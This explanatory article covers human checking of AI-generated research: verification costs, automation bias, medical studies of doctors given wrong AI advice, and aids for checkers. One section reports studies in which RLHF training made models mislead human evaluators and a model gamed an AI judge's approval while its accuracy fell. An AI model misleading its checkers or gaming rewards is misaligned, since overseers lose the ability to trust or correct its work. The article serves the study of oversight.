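# Human oversight of AI-generated research: telling correct answers from plausible ones

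## What checking AI research involves

Human oversight of AI-generated research means people checking whether the proofs, calculations, code and papers that AI systems produce are correct, and acting on what they find. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they can now work on a research problem for hours without a person's help. Their writing is fluent whether the content is right or wrong, so the main task is verification, which means finding out whether an output is correct rather than whether it looks correct.

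On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction on which two further papers depended. A reader who took that construction on trust could have checked either of the dependent papers line by line and missed the error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, and said that this is normal at the frontier of mathematics. These figures include only the errors found by then, and nobody knew how many the manuscripts contained in total.

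Dealing with such an error involves evaluating, objecting and redirecting. Evaluating means deciding whether the output is correct. Objecting means explaining the fault to someone who can act on it, with a reason they can check. Redirecting means telling the AI system what to do differently once its approach has turned out to be wrong. With the sign error, evaluating meant redoing the step, and objecting meant identifying the step and the papers that relied on it. Redirecting would also require judging whether the argument still holds with the sign corrected or the whole approach must be abandoned. A person can manage one of these and fail at the next. A programmer whose test fails knows that the code is wrong but may not know why, and a referee who can point to the false line of a proof may be unable to suggest a better approach.

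### Checking compared with producing

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, so people can supervise more research than they could do themselves. For example, suppose someone wants to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions to reach the answer, 83 times 97. Confirming that answer takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the number grows. For a 600-digit number, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but the published factoring methods would take ordinary computers longer than anyone could wait.

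This check takes little work because one multiplication tests the whole claim, regardless of how the factors were found. The checker doesn't need to examine the search or trust whoever did it.

No single operation can check a long proof, and a 200-step argument holds only if every step holds. If one step is false, a referee who reads a random half of the steps has a 50% chance of never reading it, and may miss the error even after reading it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning good at some difficult tasks and poor at some simpler ones. An ingenious step is therefore weak evidence that the routine step after it is correct.

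Some claims are hard to check because the test is slow. A model can propose in a minute that a drug taken at fifty will delay dementia at seventy. A reviewer can criticise the reasoning the same afternoon, but only a trial that runs for decades would show whether the drug works. Claims that an idea is new are easier to refute than to confirm, because one earlier paper is enough to refute them and there is no quick way to show that no such paper exists.

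An easy check may also test the wrong thing. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated research, describes failures such as ideas that look promising until someone carries them out, and programs that implement the wrong algorithm but run without error messages. Running such a program tests only whether it runs.

The length of an output doesn't indicate how long it will take to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief response can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to assess. They use "verification debt" for the checking that remains to be done when someone builds on a claim before examining it. They argue that an unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, and that the debt begins when the idea supports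 an experiment or becomes a premise for another claim. Their paper is a commentary and presents no measurements, but the two papers invalidated by the sign error fit its description well. Researchers disagree about whether alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, is easy or hard to check.

### Automation bias and ground truth

People often skip checks they could make. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when there is evidence against it. Research on this bias is older than language models. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention.

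The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a physicist copies a wrong coefficient from a model's derivation into a paper. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a researcher might ask a model to list the faults in a dataset, then overlook duplicate records that the list left out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the same two terms and also describes the opposite failing, disuse, when people stop relying on an aid, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

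Studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that a system's explanations of its answers can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when verifying the output is easy relative to solving the task alone, as with factoring. For a long derivation, an explanation adds more of the kind of text that the reader was already failing to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with computer advice, likewise names the complexity of verifying an output as a possible cause of over-reliance, and calls the evidence on time pressure mixed.

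*Stuck on Suggestions* measures the bias using a method proposed in a 2012 review. Experimenters record a person's own judgement, show them the machine's wrong answer, and count how often they give up a correct judgement. Many of the measured rates come from medicine. The method works only when experimenters have ground truth, an independently known right answer to score an output against. They get it by choosing solved problems or planting errors themselves. Researchers working on an open question have no ground truth.

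### Suspicion and discrimination

A reviewer who rejected everything would avoid every commission error but show no skill. The detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects) would both be 100%. General suspicion raises both rates. A skilled reviewer discriminates, which means rejecting wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

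Telling people to be careful can easily make them more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a requirement that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls a vague recognition of human fallibility. Someone can be aware of the bias and still not know which outputs are wrong. People also do not always lean towards trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US military academy at West Point and the general public, and found that both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This result shows a lean towards rejection, though it covers only commission errors, and it does not measure how well people told good advice from bad.

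Some arithmetic shows what a reviewer's two rates do to the quality of accepted work. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Wrong outputs get through in the proportion $(1-c)(1-d)$ and correct ones in the proportion $c(1-f)$, so the wrong share of accepted work is

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-d)}{(1-c)(1-d)+c(1-f)}$$

If $d$ equals $f$, the expression reduces to $1-c$, the error rate before review. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct and that a suspicious reviewer rejects 90% of both the correct and the wrong ones. The reviewer catches 90 of the 100 wrong outputs but also rejects 810 correct ones. Of the 100 outputs left, 10 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10%.

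The next example uses invented numbers to compare how well a reviewer checks work from an older AI system and from a better one. The better system makes fewer errors, but those that remain are assumed to be subtler, so the share the reviewer catches falls from 60% to 20%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Older system ($c=0.9$, $d=0.6$, $f=0.1$) | Better system ($c=0.98$, $d=0.2$, $f=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
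| Errors caught | 60 | 4 |
| Errors accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 90 | 98 |
| Wrong share of accepted work | 4.7% | 1.8% |

The better system leaves fewer errors in the accepted work, almost entirely because it makes fewer to begin with. Review reduced the error rate from 10% to 4.7% for the older system and from 2% to 1.8% for the better one. At an hour per output, the reviewer spent about 17 hours for each error caught with the older system and 250 with the better one. The share of rejections that were justified fell from two in five to about one in 25. Someone paying for those hours would be tempted to stop. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much damage one of the 16 remaining errors can do, which the formula does not include.

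Without ground truth, the reviewer would struggle to know how well their checking works. With the better system, this reviewer rejects 102 of every 1,000 outputs. A colleague with no skill who rejected a tenth of outputs at random would reject about 100. No one could tell from their rejection records which of them was the skilled reviewer.

### Two senses of keeping up

The question of whether people can keep up with AI research has two meanings, and they call for different remedies.

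One difficulty is that AI systems can produce papers faster than referees can check them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the company's October release used computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Kong and colleagues describe an automated system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper took five hours to referee (an assumption, and for many papers a low one), checking the output of that nine-and-a-half-day run would take more than twelve working weeks of a referee's time. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes the general point that when a researcher can produce $k$ times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays fixed, the checking time for each manuscript falls to about $1/k$ of what it was.

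In the invented example, a higher volume of output can undo the gain. If the better system produces ten times as much and the reviewer's rates stay the same, 160 wrong results enter the accepted work, compared with 40 under the older system. The rates would probably get worse, because the reviewer would have a tenth of the time for each output.

According to publishers' figures cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. In data from one large submission system, review invitations more than doubled over eight years, but the share that people accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, so reviewers agreed to roughly the same number of reviews. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) reports that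 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. AI is only one possible cause of these increases. Achim also cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said that AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

Achim's own contribution is an economic model in which making papers easier to produce does harm beyond adding to the reading. Ambitious papers used to be hard to produce, which helped editors tell strong researchers from weak ones before peer review. As production gets easier, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones. More of the reviewers' attention then goes to weaker work, and since reviewers in the model give time according to how much science they expect it to establish, they give less of it. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops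 growing and may shrink, even if editors respond as well as they can. This harm doesn't occur in a version of the model where editors can observe quality directly. The result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about what motivates reviewers, but it attributes the harm to the loss of an easy way to judge quality rather than to the number of papers.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) predicts that the bottleneck in science will move from generating ideas to verifying them. It proposes using AI for the verification too, and cites a case in which a model found a subtle flaw in an advanced cryptographic proof. AI reviewers can ease the shortage of human reviewing time, but measuring their detection and false alarm rates requires testing them on work whose correctness is already known.

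Reviewers may also fail to keep up because the work is too difficult for them to see its errors, however long they take. Celik and Al-Hashimi call this the cognitive gap, and observe that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, or be beyond a researcher from another field. Experts can find themselves in the novice's position. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted after OpenAI's release, described a senior colleague who saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Bad exposition may account for some of that, and a rewrite would fix it, but ideas that no human reader has met before would be harder to deal with.

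Reviewers may miss errors because they lack time or because they lack knowledge, and it is hard to tell which from the missed errors alone. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving reviewers outputs with known errors and as much time as they liked. If the detection rate kept rising as they spent more time, the reviewers had been short of time, and more reviewers or fewer submissions would help. If it levelled off, more reviewers with the same gaps in their knowledge would miss the same errors.

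## Doctors given wrong advice by a machine

Medicine is well suited to experiments on wrong advice from a machine. Researchers can take old cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis, and ask practising doctors to judge them after seeing advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

The idea of automation bias came from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots in automated cockpits in the 1990s. A pilot may miss a fault that triggers no alert, or obey a false alert that the other instruments contradict. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both errors to attention, arguing that people watch less closely whatever a machine already monitors.

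If that account is right, we would expect people who receive wrong advice to look less at the evidence too. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study that found this. When the AI missed a cancer, radiologists fixed their gaze on the images less often and for less time. The share of cancers that the median reader caught fell from 71% to 39%. These were omission errors, whereas most of the medical experiments test commission errors.

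### The mammogram experiment of 2023

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every image came with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system. The researchers simulated the AI and controlled which suggestions were wrong.

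The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Number | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so those cases alone would not have shown the difference between them. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said the effect on highly experienced readers had been a surprise.

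The simulated system was wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, a high error rate for a medical device. This could have biased the result in either direction. Frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so they might have trusted a better system even more. On the other hand, a real system tends to fail on difficult images, while an experimenter can assign a wrong category to an easy one.

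The experiment also had no readings made without advice. The fall from about 80% to 20% is the difference between images that came with right suggestions and images that came with wrong ones. The right suggestions probably raised the first figure, so the harm from wrong suggestions, compared with no advice, was probably less than 60 percentage points.

### Right judgements that doctors gave up

*Stuck on Suggestions* uses a before-and-after method that can measure that harm. It counts negative consultations, cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Twenty-eight pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue), estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they did so again with the output of a real AI program.

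An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Suppose the true value was 20%. A pathologist who first wrote 15%, saw the program's figure of 40% and then wrote 30% had changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one, which was a negative consultation.

In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% threshold, where the decision changes, to agree with the program. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 were about 7% of all assisted estimates, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The program still brought the average estimate closer to the truth, so an aid can improve accuracy on average while causing more wrong decisions than it corrects.

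Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 negative consultations out of 280 with the countdown and the same number without it. In those cases, time pressure increased the participants' average error from 19 to 28 percentage points. Participants also gave the program's figure more weight when they were rushed. With only 19 negative consultations in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference in frequency, and a countdown only roughly imitates a long queue of cases.

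The 7% figure needs careful interpretation because it is a share of all assisted estimates. A negative consultation can happen only when the program is wrong and the person was right before consulting it, so the rate depends on how often the program is wrong as well as how readily people follow it.

### A program that was seldom wrong

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, with and without an AI program, at least four weeks apart. Half of the pathologists started with the program. Accuracy was 83.2% without the program and 91.7% with it.

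Across 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, the pathologists were wrong without the program and right with it in 477 pairs (9.1%). The reverse happened in 32 pairs (0.6%). The program's prediction was correct in 20 of those 32, so wrong advice cannot have caused those errors. The other 12 were negative consultations. Their rate was 0.2%, compared with 7% in the tumour-cell study.

This rate is low more because the program was usually right than because the pathologists caught its errors. The program was wrong in only 120 observations, which came from 15 cases that all eight pathologists read. The final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (77.5%) and was correct in only 26 (21.7%). When the suggestion was wrong, the 27 radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gave correct ratings about 27% of the time on average. They therefore adopted at most about 73% of the wrong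 suggestions, since they may have rejected some and chosen another wrong category. On this measure, the pathologists resisted wrong advice no better than the radiologists did, although their program was wrong far less often.

However, a pathologist could match a wrong prediction without being misled by it. In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so any wrong answer on those tasks matched the program's. The pathologists had been right without the program in 34 of the 120 observations. They kept the right diagnosis in 22 of these and lost it in 12, or 35%. Across all 15 cases, their accuracy was 28% without the program and 22% with its wrong advice. The program mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also got wrong, so they had little accuracy to lose, and their review was weakest on the cases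 that most needed it.

If a final diagnosis that differs from the prediction counts as a rejection, the published counts show that the pathologists rejected 27 of the 120 wrong predictions (22.5%) and 344 of the 5,144 right ones (6.7%). They could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but they rejected about 13 right ones for every wrong one. The program alone was correct in 97.7% of observations, so accepting every prediction would have produced better results than the pathologists achieved with the program's help. This comparison applies to cases like those in the trial, which took place at a single hospital, and doesn't show how the program would perform on unfamiliar kinds of slides.

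All 15 errors were among the 242 cases, out of 658, where the program had assigned the lowest probability to its own answer. The pathologists did not see these probabilities. If they had, they could have concentrated on those 242 cases. In 2023, Dratsch had proposed showing confidence levels as a safeguard, but this helps only when a system is less confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

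*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, found a similar division. Large randomised trials show benefits in narrow detection tasks. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with weaker designs. The large trials measure the average effect of advice that is mostly right, while the small experiments test what happens when the advice is wrong, so both findings can be true.

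### Training and explanations

Researchers have also tested whether doctors are better at resisting a language model's wrong advice if they have had training in AI or can see how the model reached its answer.

The main evidence on training is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

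The doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those with the altered advice scored 73.3%, and their first choice was correct in 76.1% of cases. The course clearly did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. It also cannot show whether the altered advice was worse than no advice, because there was no group without AI.

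In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant that used GPT-4o generated suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them in only some of the consultations. This made it possible to measure how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the assistant's advice. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Without the hidden suggestions, the study would have counted all of the 55.8% as adoption. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors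 listed the right diagnosis among up to three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not.

Two studies of explanations seem to conflict. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 doctors five cases each of rare blood disease. The doctors diagnosed each case alone, again after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The list improved their results, but the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, doctors mostly failed to improve or did worse, and reading the reasoning did not change that.

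This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may appear, because Yu and colleagues grouped doctors who got worse with doctors who stayed the same, and a list that lacks the answer is unlikely to help someone who doesn't know it. Their estimate is also very imprecise. The odds of not improving were 46 times as high when the list lacked the answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. The study does show that the doctors did not use the model's reasoning to recover from its mistakes.

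Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, who all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group that worked alone. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

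Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, not with the plain diagnosis. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time with the list, about 30% with the reasoning, and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. These figures are based on only four to seven cases per format. The model was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, at 80% compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis, so that group received better advice. The advantage of reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for this but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

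The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither shows that doctors are better at rejecting a model's wrong answers when they read its reasoning than when they see the answer alone. The ranked list may itself do harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth.

### What expertise protects against

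Knowledge of the subject gives some protection. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. However, there were only five very experienced radiologists, and they still got more than half of those cases wrong. In the tumour-cell study, people with more years of practice gave the program's figure less weight, as did those who had been more confident in their own unaided estimates.

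By contrast, participants who felt surer of an assisted estimate had relied on the program more. AI assistance also raised average confidence in both that study and the lung trial. A reviewer's confidence after reading an AI system's answer is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has checked it.

Doctors who benefit most from right advice also tend to be the least able to resist wrong advice. In the lung trial, junior pathologists' accuracy rose by 12.5 points with the program, and senior pathologists' by 4.4. In the blood disease study, doctors without specialist training improved enough that their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the specialists, who did not improve significantly. In the mammogram results, the difference between less and more experienced doctors appeared only when the advice was wrong, so a department that looked only at average results might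 miss it and conclude that juniors with AI could replace specialists.

### From diagnosis to research

Some of these findings probably apply to people who review AI-generated research. They are likely to miss errors on problems they find hard, and a reliable system will give them little practice at finding errors. The lung trial may be a better guide to newer systems than the mammogram experiment, because the lung program made few mistakes and reviewers accepted most of them. The language models in these trials, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

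These acceptance rates should not be applied to the review of research. A diagnosis is short, it has a right answer, and doctors usually make it under a time limit. The pathologists in the lung trial spent a median of 76 seconds on each case when using the program, and the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes. A referee can spend weeks on a proof, repeat a calculation or ask a colleague. None of these trials tested whether that much extra time would raise the detection rate.

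Research is also harder to review independently. A radiologist can rate a mammogram before seeing the machine's suggestion and then compare the two, but a mathematician usually cannot prove a new theorem before reading the AI system's proof, and so has no correct first answer that the proof could overturn. The nearest equivalent is to judge smaller pieces, for example by deciding whether an intermediate claim seems true, and looking for a counterexample, before reading the argument for it.

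## People checking model answers in experiments, with and without help

Researchers have also applied the design of the medical experiments to tasks closer to research, including checking computer programs, factual claims and answers about long documents. Some compare models before and after a particular kind of training. Others compare forms of help for the checker, such as passages from the source, a written explanation or a second AI system's criticism of the first system's work.

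### Training a model on people's approval

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes several answers to the same request, and people rate or compare them. The developers use these ratings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate any answer. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that it produces highly rated answers more often.

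The ratings record what people believe to be correct, which can differ from what is correct. As before, let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The share of outputs that raters approve is

$$c(1-f)+(1-c)(1-d)$$

Training can increase this share by making more answers correct, which raises $c$, or by making wrong answers harder to detect, which lowers $d$. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, so they approve 65% of all answers. Approval rises to 70% if the share of correct answers rises to 60%, or if that share stays the same and the detection rate falls to 50%. The reward is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which change is easier for the model to learn.

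In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

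The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
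| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. However, these programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. The training had encouraged this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

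Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code and disputed how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. Their work is reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the ICLR Blogposts site. They found that the software had cut the reading passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not received the passages at all, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

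They reran one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either.

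When a model cannot work out the answer, it can gain approval only by sounding right. Otherwise, it may gain more by being right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training, but it may be a better guide to training on research problems that are too hard for both the model and its raters. According to the reanalysis, training on approval does create an incentive to mislead, but the experiment probably does not show whether, or how much, models act on it in standard RLHF.

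*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found related effects. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80% and, on one of the study's benchmarks, increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. This evidence is about how the model wrote, so it doesn't show how many more errors a checker would miss.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that measured accuracy directly, but with an AI judge in place of human raters. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The researchers could see the fall only because they had the right answers. On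 open problems, they would have seen the approval rise and might have concluded that the model was still improving.

### The source, a passage or an explanation

Developers can also help the person checking the answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help in an experiment with 162 crowd workers. Each participant checked 15 short answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong.

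One group had the full article. Another had three paragraphs from it, which a search program had chosen because they shared the most relevant words with the answer. The last group had an explanation written by a language model and could not open the article.

| Help | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
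| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 21% |

The times cover only the answers that participants judged correctly. The last three columns are calculations from the published averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

Both aids saved time, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for those with the article and 19% for those with the paragraphs. Their overall accuracy was similar because they accepted nearly every correct answer, and most answers were correct. If half of the answers had been wrong and each group had accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers, the explanation group would have been right 69% of the time and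 the other two groups 82%. If only 2% had been wrong, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 97%, while missing 60% of the errors. When errors are rare, a checking aid can therefore score well on overall accuracy even if the people who use it catch few of them.

The paragraphs seem to have made people more suspicious, since this group rejected more of the correct answers as well as more of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues suggest people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts such as a location. On lists and summaries, which required combining several parts of the article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations.

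An explanation is evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would tend to come with a less convincing one. In this experiment 70% of the answers were correct, so the odds that an answer was correct were 7 to 3 before anyone read an explanation. Suppose that the model can write a convincing explanation for 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the odds should be

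$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{0.95}{0.80}\approx 2.8$$

This is a probability of 73%, slightly above the original 70%. A reader whose confidence rises well above 73% is responding to the quality of the writing.

This problem is especially likely when the explanation comes from the same source as the answer. A model that has misread a document may misread it in the same way when it explains its answer. Irons and colleagues also asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes gave reasons against a wrong one. A paragraph copied from the article does not depend on the model's interpretation. If the answer places a study in Canada and the paragraph places it in Scotland, the reader can see the conflict.

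The instructions may have increased the effect by telling participants that "a different AI will check the answer", although the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, had produced both the correct answers and the explanations. Participants might have been more careful if they had known this. By contrast, radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw only its diagnosis. Unlike the explanation group in the GPT-OSS-20B experiment, they could study the case themselves.

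Links to the evidence also helped in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the documents in a court case. Reviewers of these cases have to check details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. Those who used the assistant made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the requirements and took 24% to 34% less time. In this task, the citation points to the fact that settles the question. Citations would probably help less with proofs, because a proof rarely contains a single sentence that settles whether it is valid.

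### AI critics

An AI system can also criticize an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out faults in programs written by ChatGPT. When the programs contained ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human reviewers' critiques in 63% of cases.

The experimenters also needed errors whose location they knew. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into working answers and asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. This made the task harder for the models, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs than human reviewers did.

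CriticGPT also learned from human ratings, so it could have learned to write critiques that merely sounded perceptive. The inserted bugs reduced this risk, because raters knew what the bug was and could check whether a critique mentioned it. CriticGPT still reported some bugs that didn't exist. When reviewers started from its comments and deleted or edited them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims.

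McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that raters had marked "flawless", and it found errors in hundreds of them. Raters had therefore approved many wrong answers, as the argument about approval predicts, but this doesn't show that the model learned to mislead anyone.

### Debate between AI systems

A critic can be wrong, and the checker may not know whether to believe it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false argument when the opposing debater points it out. The method works if false claims are easier to refute than to defend.

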